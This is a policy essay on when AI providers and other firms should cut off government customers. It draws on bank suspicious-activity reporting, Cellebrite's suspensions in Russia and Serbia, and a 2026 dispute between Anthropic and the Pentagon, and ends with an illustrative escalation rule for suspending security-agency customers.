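The US has also tried lowering the threshold for refusing arms transfers. Under a 2018 policy, officials had to refuse a transfer only if they actually knew that the recipient would use the weapons for atrocities or similar crimes. In 2023, the Biden administration changed the policy to require refusal if such use was "more likely than not". GAO found that the State Department did not stop or pause a single transfer as a result. Officials told GAO that their existing procedures already met the new standard, and that they prefer altering a doubtful request to refusing it. The Trump administration scrapped the change in March 2025.

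Even willing officials need time to investigate. By April 2025, the State Department had received 634 reports of civilians harmed by forces that may have used American weapons. It had planned to finish each case within two months, but it had not begun to examine 473 of them. The department estimated that each case would take 100 hours. At that rate, the five full-time staff it had in late 2024 would need more than six years to finish all 634.

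### Banks that report too much

American banks must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about transactions they find suspicious. A bank may be fined heavily for failing to report a crime but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties during the year.

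Előd Takáts, an economist, explained how fines can lead to too many reports. In simplified form, Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, has a bank report a transaction whenever

p × q × F > c

Here p is the chance that the transaction is money laundering, q is the chance that the government would find out, F is the fine for not reporting it, and c is the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs $500 and the government would discover one in ten crimes. The fine is $25 million, the amount Riggs Bank paid in 2004 for failing to file reports. The bank should then report any transaction with more than a one in 5,000 chance of being money laundering.

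This is the cost-loss model with the bank's fine in place of the harm to victims. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the police learn no more about whom to investigate than if it had reported nothing. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that false alarms cost the bank money too.

In the US, fines and reports both rose from the late 1990s, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. That fits the theory, though other changes in policing could have had the same effect. Evidence from Italy goes against the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to poor reports. Inspectors can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, which may encourage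 better judgment than a fine for one missed report.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks about their activity in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank that kept records, the police followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a question from the police. The institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports, but FinCEN's figures also suggest that few reports start an investigation.

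In fiscal year 2025, bank filings started 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates from this and earlier data that bank filings started about 275 cases. By FinCEN's percentages, suspicious activity reports alone started about 275 cases, and all bank filings together started about 308. Suspicious activity reports therefore started roughly one IRS case for every 17,000 filed.

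Other agencies also use the reports, which seem to help more with investigations already under way than with starting new ones. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, investigators had at least one bank filing on the main suspect. The FBI linked bank filings to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

Banks also file a report on every cash transaction above $10,000, and they filed 21.5 million in 2025. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

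A bank can meet its duty by filing a report on suspicious money, and it can often keep handling that money and earning fees from it (BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were at the Heart of the FinCEN Files*). Banks also have little chance to improve their reports, because the police give FinCEN limited information about which ones the police use (American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*).

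### Who can waive the rule?

| Rule | Who measures the condition | Who can waive it | What a waiver costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh flood plan | Flood forecasters | The UN relief coordinator, who runs the fund | Breaking a plan that UN agencies have just endorsed |
| Pandemic bonds | An independent firm | Nobody, unless investors agree | Investors' money |
| Coup clause | The administration, with no deadline | The secretary of state, since fiscal year 2023 | A justification to Congress; saying nothing costs less |
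| Genocide Convention | Each government for itself | Nobody formally, but a government can avoid the word | Criticism, often years later |
| Leahy laws | State Department staff, or the deputy secretary for Israel | The secretary of state, by finding that the other government is dealing with the abuse | A formal finding that critics can attack |
| Suspicious activity reports | The bank | The bank, by not filing | A possible fine, if the transaction proves criminal |

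Payments were made once the outside measurement met the condition. When the officials who would have to act also decided whether the condition was met, they could avoid acting by not deciding. Outside measurement may not explain the difference, because the actions themselves were not equally hard to take. Giving a Bangladeshi family $53 takes nothing away from a powerful ally of the United States, while cutting off aid to Egypt's army would have been hard under any rule.

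The Leahy laws offer a fairer test because one department applies the same standard to many countries. Its specialists settled most cases quickly, while the Israeli cases stalled on their way to senior officials. But those cases were probably sent up because they were politically difficult, so letting the specialists decide them might not have changed the result.

The penalty for departing from a rule can also be too small or too large. The Obama administration could ignore the coup clause by staying silent, while a bank that decides not to report risks millions of dollars. None of these cases shows how large the penalty should be, though the banks' experience is a good reason not to punish only failures to act.

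### Where an AI provider's position differs

The Bangladesh pilot is good evidence for automatic steps that do little harm when the forecast is wrong, but weak evidence for automatic suspensions. If the Jamuna had not flooded, 23,000 poor families would still have had money for an extra two weeks of food. A false alarm that cut off a hospital's AI service would harm the hospital and bring it no such benefit.

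Unlike a river, people can also change their behavior to avoid a trigger they know about. Criminals split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and 18% of the alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey concerned this practice. The US government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not avoid suspicious activity reports in the same way. If an AI provider published an exact trigger, a police force that wanted to keep its account could stay just below it. But if the provider kept the trigger secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had followed its own rule.

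An AI provider can also rewrite its policy more easily than the World Bank could change a contract with investors. The provider would usually decide whether the condition has been met and lose revenue if it acts, much like the administration that had to decide about Egypt. But it has an advantage over that administration, because it can bind itself by contract before the customer becomes important.

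Lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge could lead providers to report too many users, as banks have done, if courts punish them only for failing to report dangerous ones.

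## What happens when a provider cuts off a government?

Even if a rule makes a provider cut off a government, it may achieve little, because the government may switch to another AI service. Mali's interception platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant who was building it. A provider has to estimate what share of the harm a cut-off would prevent, because the action threshold depends partly on that share.

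### How quickly can a government switch?

Some of the best evidence comes from the US government's attempt to drop a provider in 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute described below. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and that the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Defense Department.

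The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, but that deadline doesn't show how long the work took. An office assistant is easy to replace. A model used in operations is harder to replace because the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. A government with fewer suppliers might need longer than the US, which can buy from every leading American developer.

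The government might also manage without a supplier. Translating intercepted messages or sorting police reports by topic doesn't require the newest model, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded.

A simple formula helps to estimate how much a cut-off would achieve. Suppose an abusive operation would last T weeks and do the same amount of harm each week. The customer needs d weeks to switch, and the harm stops while it does so. The replacement then allows a fraction q of the earlier weekly harm. The share of harm prevented is

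r = d/T + (1 − d/T)(1 − q)

Here d/T is the harm avoided while the customer has no model, and the rest is the harm avoided later because the replacement is worse. The figures below are invented.

| Length of the operation | Time needed to switch | Harm possible with the replacement | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 weeks | 100% | 4% |
| Two years | 4 weeks | 90% | 13% |
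| Two years | 26 weeks | 90% | 33% |
| Six weeks | 4 weeks | 100% | 67% |

A cut-off works best against a customer with a deadline. If a ministry wants a list of protest organisers before an election in six weeks, losing access for four of those weeks could ruin the plan. But the formula treats delayed harm as prevented harm, which overstates the benefit of a cut-off when there is no deadline. A police force that loses access for a month may just work through its backlog once it has a replacement model.

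A public cut-off also exposes the customer. People who may be under surveillance get a warning, their lawyers get something to cite, and other vendors learn what the customer might ask them to help with. Closing the account quietly loses these benefits, but it may be necessary if an announcement would endanger a source.

### Cellebrite in Russia and Serbia

Makers of surveillance tools have faced these problems longer than AI companies have. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces a device called UFED that gets past a phone's lock and copies its contents. It has publicly cut off customers in Russia and Serbia, and researchers have traced some of what happened afterward.

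In 2020, a human rights lawyer and the newspaper Haaretz revealed that Russia's Investigative Committee had used Cellebrite's tools more than 26,000 times. In March 2021, Cellebrite announced it was ending sales to Russia and halting existing licences immediately. Three months later, Russia's interior ministry used Cellebrite's UFED tool on devices belonging to Andrey Pivovarov, a jailed opposition activist, according to Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026). Officials searched his messages for the names of opposition figures and people he worked with. A court later sentenced him to four years in prison.

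The evidence that Russia used Cellebrite's tool after the company pulled out is unusually good. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* matches traces on Pivovarov's iPhone with a forensic report that the ministry prepared for his prosecution. Citizen Lab blames the product's design for the continued use. The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite tool after company pulled out of country* explains that the devices had an offline mode and that many of their functions kept working long after updates stopped.

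Cellebrite replied in June 2026 that any use after March 2021 was unauthorised, and that whatever remained in Russia was obsolete and "ineffective today". The second claim could be true, because phone makers keep changing their security and an old device will open fewer and fewer new phones. But that would not have helped Pivovarov in 2021. Access Now also cites a Russian human rights group's investigation suggesting that officials may have obtained software updates years after Cellebrite left.

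An AI model on a customer's own computers would probably stay useful for longer than a phone-cracking device. The California court found that deployed copies of Claude are static and do not degrade on their own. Phone makers can patch the flaws that a cracking device relies on, but no such update would stop a model from summarising intercepted letters. A copy that can do that today could still do it in five years, although it would fall behind newer models.

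Suspending a customer also doesn't remedy past abuses or fix the provider's checks, as Serbia shows. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of journalists and activists. The company suspended "the relevant customers" in February 2025. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called this a critical first step. The organisation wanted Serbia to investigate the abuses and compensate victims, and Cellebrite to overhaul its checks before reinstating anyone or issuing new licences in the country.

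Two months later, the interior ministry bought more than 30 licences for Cellebrite tools from a Belgrade company, as part of a four-year contract. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, which draws on reporting by Radio Free Europe, says police held 15 licences for one version of UFED alone. Cellebrite had not named the customers it suspended, so these licences may have gone to other units. But a suspended unit could easily borrow a device from another unit.

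A police force can also receive equipment as a donation. Norway's foreign ministry had donated UFED, Cellebrite's forensic tool, to Serbia's interior ministry through a UN office, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia*. A provider that checks only its direct customers would miss both the reseller and the donor.

The Serbian authorities also had other tools, including their own spyware, NoviSpy. The Pegasus infection that Citizen Lab reported in autumn 2026 suggests that surveillance of activists continued in some form. The suspension may still have reduced illegal phone searches, but nobody has published counts from before and after February 2025.

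Serbia was a rare case in which Cellebrite publicly cut off a customer after documented abuse, according to *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). Citizen Lab later found traces of the company's tools on all four of the Jordanian activists' phones it analysed. The Record's *Jordan used Cellebrite against activists* reports that Cellebrite did not deny this but would not discuss specifics. It also reports that, after a similar case in Kenya, Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton urged the company to publish how it vets customers. Cutting off one government is unlikely to deter others if they can see that most offenders keep their licences.

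### What a provider loses by leaving

A provider that ends a contract can no longer influence the customer or see what it does. Cellebrite can now say that Russia's later use of its products was unauthorised, but it cannot stop that use.

A provider's threat to leave is most effective when rivals have nothing as good. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors to choose from. By April, after the government had tried to ban the company, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A provider in that position could ask for significant concessions in return for access, but it would lose that chance if it left permanently.

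A provider keeps some of this leverage if it sets conditions for ending a suspension. It could offer to restore service if the ministry disciplines the officers responsible, accepts an outside inspector, and moves from an air-gapped copy to a hosted one. Amnesty's demands in Serbia could have served as such conditions, but Cellebrite has not said publicly that it set any.

A provider can also use its leverage over a profitable customer as an excuse to keep serving it indefinitely. Leverage is a reason to stay only if the provider has asked for something specific and the customer has a reason to agree. A secret police force that could install an open-weight model next week has very little reason to agree.

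Access Now wants makers of phone-cracking tools to build in "killswitches" that disable the technology and block future updates. An AI provider already has a killswitch for a model it hosts. For a disconnected copy, the provider could issue a licence that expires unless the customer renews it every few months. That would limit how long the copy ran after a cut-off, but an army might reasonably refuse to depend on software that could stop working during a war.

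### Who else loses service?

A provider that restricts a whole country also cuts off clinics, newspapers and aid groups. Banks did something similar, known as de-risking, when they closed the accounts of whole categories of customers in places such as Somalia. These customers brought in little profit, and a bank that missed one money launderer among them could face a huge fine.

In 2013, Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including the largest serving Somalia. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the US to Somalia, did the same. Oxfam and its partners estimated at the time that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in aid.

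GAO later interviewed 12 firms that sent money to Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. It reported in 2018 that all 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them, and that nine had begun using channels outside the banks, such as cash couriers. The Treasury's data could not show how much money had moved to those channels. Banks had reduced their own risk but made some of the money harder for the authorities to trace.

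Aid groups had similar trouble. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had problems with banks, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for extra paperwork. About 42% said they carried cash when they could not send money through a bank. Carrying cash is more dangerous for aid workers than using a bank, and it makes it harder for donors to check where the money went.

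Software companies have also withdrawn from whole countries. In 2019, GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Iranian developers, most of whom GitHub had presumably never regarded as dangerous, did not regain full service until January 2021, after GitHub got a licence from the US government.

Losing access to an AI model is less serious than losing a family's income from abroad, and many people could get round a restriction with a VPN or a free open-weight model. An interior ministry with engineers, servers and a budget could do this more easily than a rural clinic, which may depend on one nurse with a phone. A countrywide ban can therefore do more lasting damage to the people least able to replace the service than to the ministry that provoked it.

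A provider could exempt hospitals, journalists and aid groups, but it would need to know who they are. Asking a dissident newspaper in a police state to prove its identity creates a record the police would want. Restricting named ministries and their contractors avoids that problem, though some of them will sign up under other names.

If an AI provider suspends a country's police, the government could retaliate by quickly blocking the service nationwide, which would hurt the provider's other users. Russia blocked Facebook in March 2022 after the company restricted Russian state media, and ordinary Russians lost an important source of uncensored news.

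### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A provider's own government can retaliate much more effectively than a foreign one. The US government retaliated against Anthropic in 2026, even though the company had not cut anyone off. Anthropic had refused to remove two limits from its contract terms with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The limits prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of weapons that kill without human control.

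| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The department awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | It asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses"; Anthropic gives up most of its limits but keeps these two |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to agree |
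| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, DC |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
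| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the department by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Congress had created the supply chain power so that the military could exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. The second threat also shows that a provider's own government might try to forbid a cut-off.

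The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, as Anthropic explained in its brief to the appeals court. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. The government's original memo had relied on the danger that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do this to a deployed model.

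The appeals court accepted a different fear, that Anthropic might change Claude before delivery. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" the company might "manipulate Claude's design". He and Judge Neomi Rao had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about any company's model, but the department's case against Anthropic rested on distrust of the company.

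The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. The California court found the wider bans unlawful, including the one on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

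Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This was its own forecast, made while it was asking for protection, but more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation, so the damage went well beyond one military contract. In April the appeals court had called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", but a smaller provider might not survive it.

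Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If a company can be punished this way for refusing a contract term, a provider that suspended a US agency over evidence of abuse should expect a response at least as severe. One case under one administration can't show how often that would happen, and a company with no public quarrel with the White House might fare better.

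The export-control order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, was separate from the government's refusal in February to be Anthropic's customer. The order limited which other customers Anthropic could serve. A provider that promises to keep supplying hospitals during a dispute with their government can therefore keep that promise only if its own government allows it.

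### Who should decide what is lawful?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The serious argument behind the accusation is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a war's funding, but the public has no vote on who runs an AI company. If each supplier could forbid uses it disliked, commanders would have to fight under rules that differed from one company to the next. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that "A company may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

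There is a real danger that one executive's decision, right or wrong, could affect the course of a war. In 2023, Elon Musk said that he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, because he thought it would make the company complicit in a major act of war. A defence official, Emil Michael, alleges that Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

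Anthropic replied that a seller may decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. This is its strongest argument, because a manufacturer often knows more than the buyer about how a product fails. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without claiming authority over military decisions, and the same reasoning applies to Claude.

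The case for the surveillance limit rests more on gaps in the law. Anthropic told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, officials may be able to obtain many scattered records legally. Combining those records into a file on every citizen used to take too many people to be practical. A model can now do much of that work, even though no legislature has voted to allow such files.

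Congress could set its own limits on military use of AI, and if they were clear, a provider would have less reason to insist on its own. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would require new reporting on large AI contractors and voluntary guidance for them, though voluntary guidance is much weaker than a ban. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to put firmer limits in the annual defence bill.

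The argument from elections is much weaker outside democracies. A military junta has no electoral mandate for a foreign company to override by refusing to serve it. Even an elected government can make persecution lawful, so allowing "all lawful uses" protects a minority only as well as the country's laws do.

Thayer and Lin both accept that a company may refuse to sell and that the government may buy elsewhere. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that will sell only on conditions. Clear limits in the original contract answer much of Thayer's objection, because the buyer can judge them before it depends on the product. His objection is much stronger when a provider adds a limit during a war, unless the provider has discovered grave abuse.

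### Can rivals agree to cut off a customer together?

A cut-off would prevent much more harm if every leading provider joined it. In the US, a company can usually choose its customers, but an agreement among rivals to refuse one is legally risky. The Sherman Act outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was illegal, even if the copying was illegal too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the engineers' defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

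AI providers would have a better case than the dress designers, because they would be giving up revenue instead of protecting it. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have not automatically condemned every joint refusal to deal. They would probably weigh how a joint refusal to serve a secret police force affected competition, and might find very little harm. But if the customer were a US agency, its own administration would also control the federal antitrust enforcers.

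Providers can avoid most of this risk by sharing facts but deciding separately. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Tips about abusive accounts, like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic about the Kenyan influence operation, seem similar if each company investigates and decides for itself. Providers can also independently adopt similar public rules, so that they respond similarly to the same evidence.

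Providers could also lobby together for sanctions, and US law generally allows such joint lobbying. Sanctions would bind every American provider, so none would have to fear losing business to a domestic rival. They would not stop the customer from downloading an open-weight model, and no government is likely to impose sanctions on its own police.

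## What would a workable trigger rule contain?

Several existing documents contain parts of a trigger rule. A toolkit for technology companies describes when to examine a country more closely, a proposal for government contracts would create a body to review them, and providers' usage policies list the penalties for misuse. None specifies how strong the evidence must be for a particular penalty.

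### When to look harder at a country

*Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) is a toolkit that advises technology companies on how to examine their effects on a conflict. JustPeace Labs, which works on technology in conflicts, published it with BSR, the consultancy that assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar. Google and Meta helped pay for it.

A company should begin this closer examination before it enters a country in conflict, releases a product that a government or militia is likely to misuse, or opens an office that could give a government power over it. It should also do so when conditions worsen in a country where it already does business. Signs of worsening conditions include internet shutdowns, attacks on people because of their identity, and arbitrary detention of journalists for what they post online.

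The company lists dangerous countries, using sources such as the Early Warning Project's ranking. It sorts them into tiers by the severity and likelihood of harm, the company's leverage, and its market share. Easterday wants companies to give market share less weight when lives are at risk, which would have mattered in Myanmar. The company should reassess the list at least quarterly. It should review the tiers quarterly for stable conflicts and at least monthly when a situation calls for it.

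The toolkit has no numerical thresholds. In a sample table, an invented country where the harm is "severe" and "certain" gets a "very high" risk score, but no formula connects those ratings to the score. Two companies could put the same country in different tiers, and a company reluctant to act could call a severe harm "moderate". Verbal scales are useful in a guide for phone companies, social networks and cloud firms, though, because a single numerical threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

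A high tier leads mainly to more meetings and a deeper assessment. Easterday urges companies to write down thresholds and name the people responsible before a crisis, but leaves the choice of thresholds to each company. The toolkit suggests using industry-wide sales bans as leverage, but these could violate US antitrust law.

### A framework for government contracts

In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the contract, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He had written an alternative for Google and later published a version of it, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

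Turner's framework forbids two uses of a provider's models. Customers may not use them to help select and attack targets unless a person exercises real control over each attack. Customers also may not use them to search bulk data to profile people who haven't been individually identified as subjects of an investigation, though some analysis in war zones is exempt. Military customers may still use the models for missile defence and logistics.

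| Where the model runs | What control the provider keeps | What the customer may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's cloud | Monitoring, updates and suspension | Any use that meets both standards |
| The customer's premises, with a connection to the provider | The same, through the connection | Any use that meets both standards |
| Air-gapped premises | The choice of model, and a licence that expires after 12 months | Translation, maintenance and other work unrelated to targeting or surveillance |

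For air-gapped sites, the provider would supply narrow models with other abilities removed. Turner accepts that a customer might restore those abilities, so he asks only that doing so take more effort than it is worth. A government can also download a general open-weight model, so the restriction protects people only to the extent that the provider's model is better than the open-weight one.

Under the framework, if a government body buys access through the ordinary commercial cloud, the provider must suspend the relevant functions within 72 hours of "a reasonable basis to believe a violation has occurred". For dedicated government contracts, the provider only has to keep the technical ability to suspend that quickly. The chief scientist and chief executive decide whether to use it, partly because a sudden suspension could endanger soldiers. The firm duty therefore applies to the customers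 that are probably less dangerous. The framework also sets no probability for "a reasonable basis", so one executive could take it to mean a 10% chance of a violation and another 60%.

A seven-member review body would check contracts that might breach either standard, normally within ten business days. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work with defence or public-sector customers. The body could not block a contract, but if it found a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could approve the contract anyway, and they would have to explain the decision in writing within 30 days. AI staff would receive a yearly report on how often this had happened, but not why.

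Turner gives the body one real power, to stop the company from removing the monitoring and suspension tools. He would also treat a company as having reason to believe there was a violation if the facts should have prompted it to inquire and it did not, so executives could not use the common excuse that they didn't know.

### What providers' policies already allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" if it suspects a violation. The tracking site ConductAtlas reports that the version effective from 12 November 2026 added warnings and limits to this list. The policy has most of a response ladder and a very low threshold for using it, since suspicion is enough. But the policy uses the word "may", so Anthropic can also do nothing.

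Government customers may get different terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause from the March 2026 version that lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring in police work.

Other companies' policies vary widely. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions across 30 developers in 2024. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, while the policy of Writer, a smaller firm, contained only 14. The developers alone decided what broke their rules and rarely explained how they enforced them.

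The clearest conditions providers set concern a customer's country and owners. Anthropic has a Supported Regions Policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI limit what they sell to Chinese-owned firms. A salesperson can apply these rules without judging anyone's conduct. But abuse doesn't trigger them, and they didn't stop the consultant in Bamako.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a company's responsibility extends beyond a "go/no-go decision on sales to governments". A usage policy could reflect this by stating the condition that triggers each penalty it already lists.

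### Access policies and rules against coups

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that each developer adopt a "Responsible Access Policy". The developer would test what people can do with a model through each kind of access, such as chatting with it or downloading its weights, and assess the skills, resources and aims of each group of users. It would then commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

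Kembery and Reed propose a grid that combines types of access with groups of users. An interior ministry might qualify for a hosted model but not a downloadable one, because the developer could never take the download back. They leave developers to fill in the conditions. They also warn that a badly implemented policy could weaken the demand for legislation without making companies more careful.

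Forethought, a research organisation, proposed rules in April 2025 to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Under these rules, AI systems should obey the law and not serve a ruling party's interests, and no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought wants the rules in contracts with governments as well as in the documents that guide models' behaviour. It argues that a government can't change a contract's terms on its own, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can punish a company that refuses to change them.

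A rule that models must obey the law would have given Claude a reason to refuse the Malian consultant's request to bypass court orders, but it would not protect a minority whose persecution is legal. Forethought also advises companies to keep logs and check users' activity against their official duties, which would help against other kinds of abuse too.

### An illustrative rule

The example rule below uses invented numbers. It applies in full to armies, police forces, intelligence services, interior ministries and anyone who works for them. The provider decides how closely to look at these customers based on their country, but uses evidence about the particular customer to decide which services to withdraw.

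| Level of scrutiny | What puts a country there | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Neither set of conditions below | Screens hosted traffic automatically and reviews contracts yearly |
| Heightened | It is in the Early Warning Project's top 30, or two independent bodies have documented that its security forces kill, torture or abduct opponents | Has people who read the local language check a sample of traffic each month, and reviews contracts quarterly |
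| Emergency | In the past year it has had a coup, a civil war or a collapse of government, or its forces have fought in a war that killed at least 1,000 civilians | Checks flagged traffic daily and reviews contracts monthly |

The top 30 is far too broad for deciding which customers to cut off, but it is good enough for deciding whose traffic to sample. The other conditions fill gaps in the ranking, which leaves out killing by foreign forces and barely reflects repression that stops short of mass killing. They will also subject some countries to unfair scrutiny. For example, Ukraine's army would be under emergency scrutiny because Russia invaded, though the burden would be small as long as it used a hosted model.

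The level also restricts air-gapped copies. In heightened and emergency countries, security customers can get them only for narrow models, such as translation tools, as in Turner's framework. This restriction depends on the country alone, but it doesn't affect copies already delivered.

| Step | Chance of grave abuse | Minimum evidence about the customer | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
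| Closer monitoring | 0.5% | One specific warning sign | 1 day | Investigator on the case |
| Questions and feature limits | 3% | One sign that an investigator has checked | 3 days | Head of investigations |
| Suspension | 10% | Direct evidence of the conduct, from traffic, records or documents | 3 days | Chief safety officer |
| Termination | 40% | Two independent sources, plus the customer's reply or failure to reply | 30 days | Chief executive |

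The percentages come from the earlier worked example of a response ladder. An investigator has two days from receiving the evidence to estimate the chance of abuse. The deadline in the table starts after that. To make the estimate, the investigator writes down how common abuse is among similar customers and how much more likely the evidence would be if this customer were an abuser than if not. Both figures are rough judgments, so the rule also requires minimum evidence to keep anyone from ending a contract on the estimate alone.

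If nobody has decided by the deadline, the step takes effect automatically, unless the step is termination, in which case the suspension continues. An executive who is too busy or nervous to decide therefore can't protect the customer by waiting.

Only the chief executive can override a step, and must give the reasons in writing. The override lapses after 30 days unless the chief executive renews it. The provider publishes the number of overrides each year, and an outside auditor reads the reasons.

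A suspended customer receives an explanation within a day, unless the explanation would expose a source. The provider first saves the records it would need for an investigation or a court. Someone who took no part in the decision hears any appeal within ten days.

Closer monitoring ends after 90 days without new evidence, and feature limits end when the customer gives an explanation that investigators can confirm. The provider lifts a suspension once the chance of abuse falls below 5%. If it used 10% for both suspending and restoring, a customer near 10% could lose and regain access every time someone revised the estimate. A terminated customer can reapply after one year if it has removed the people responsible and accepts an outside inspector.

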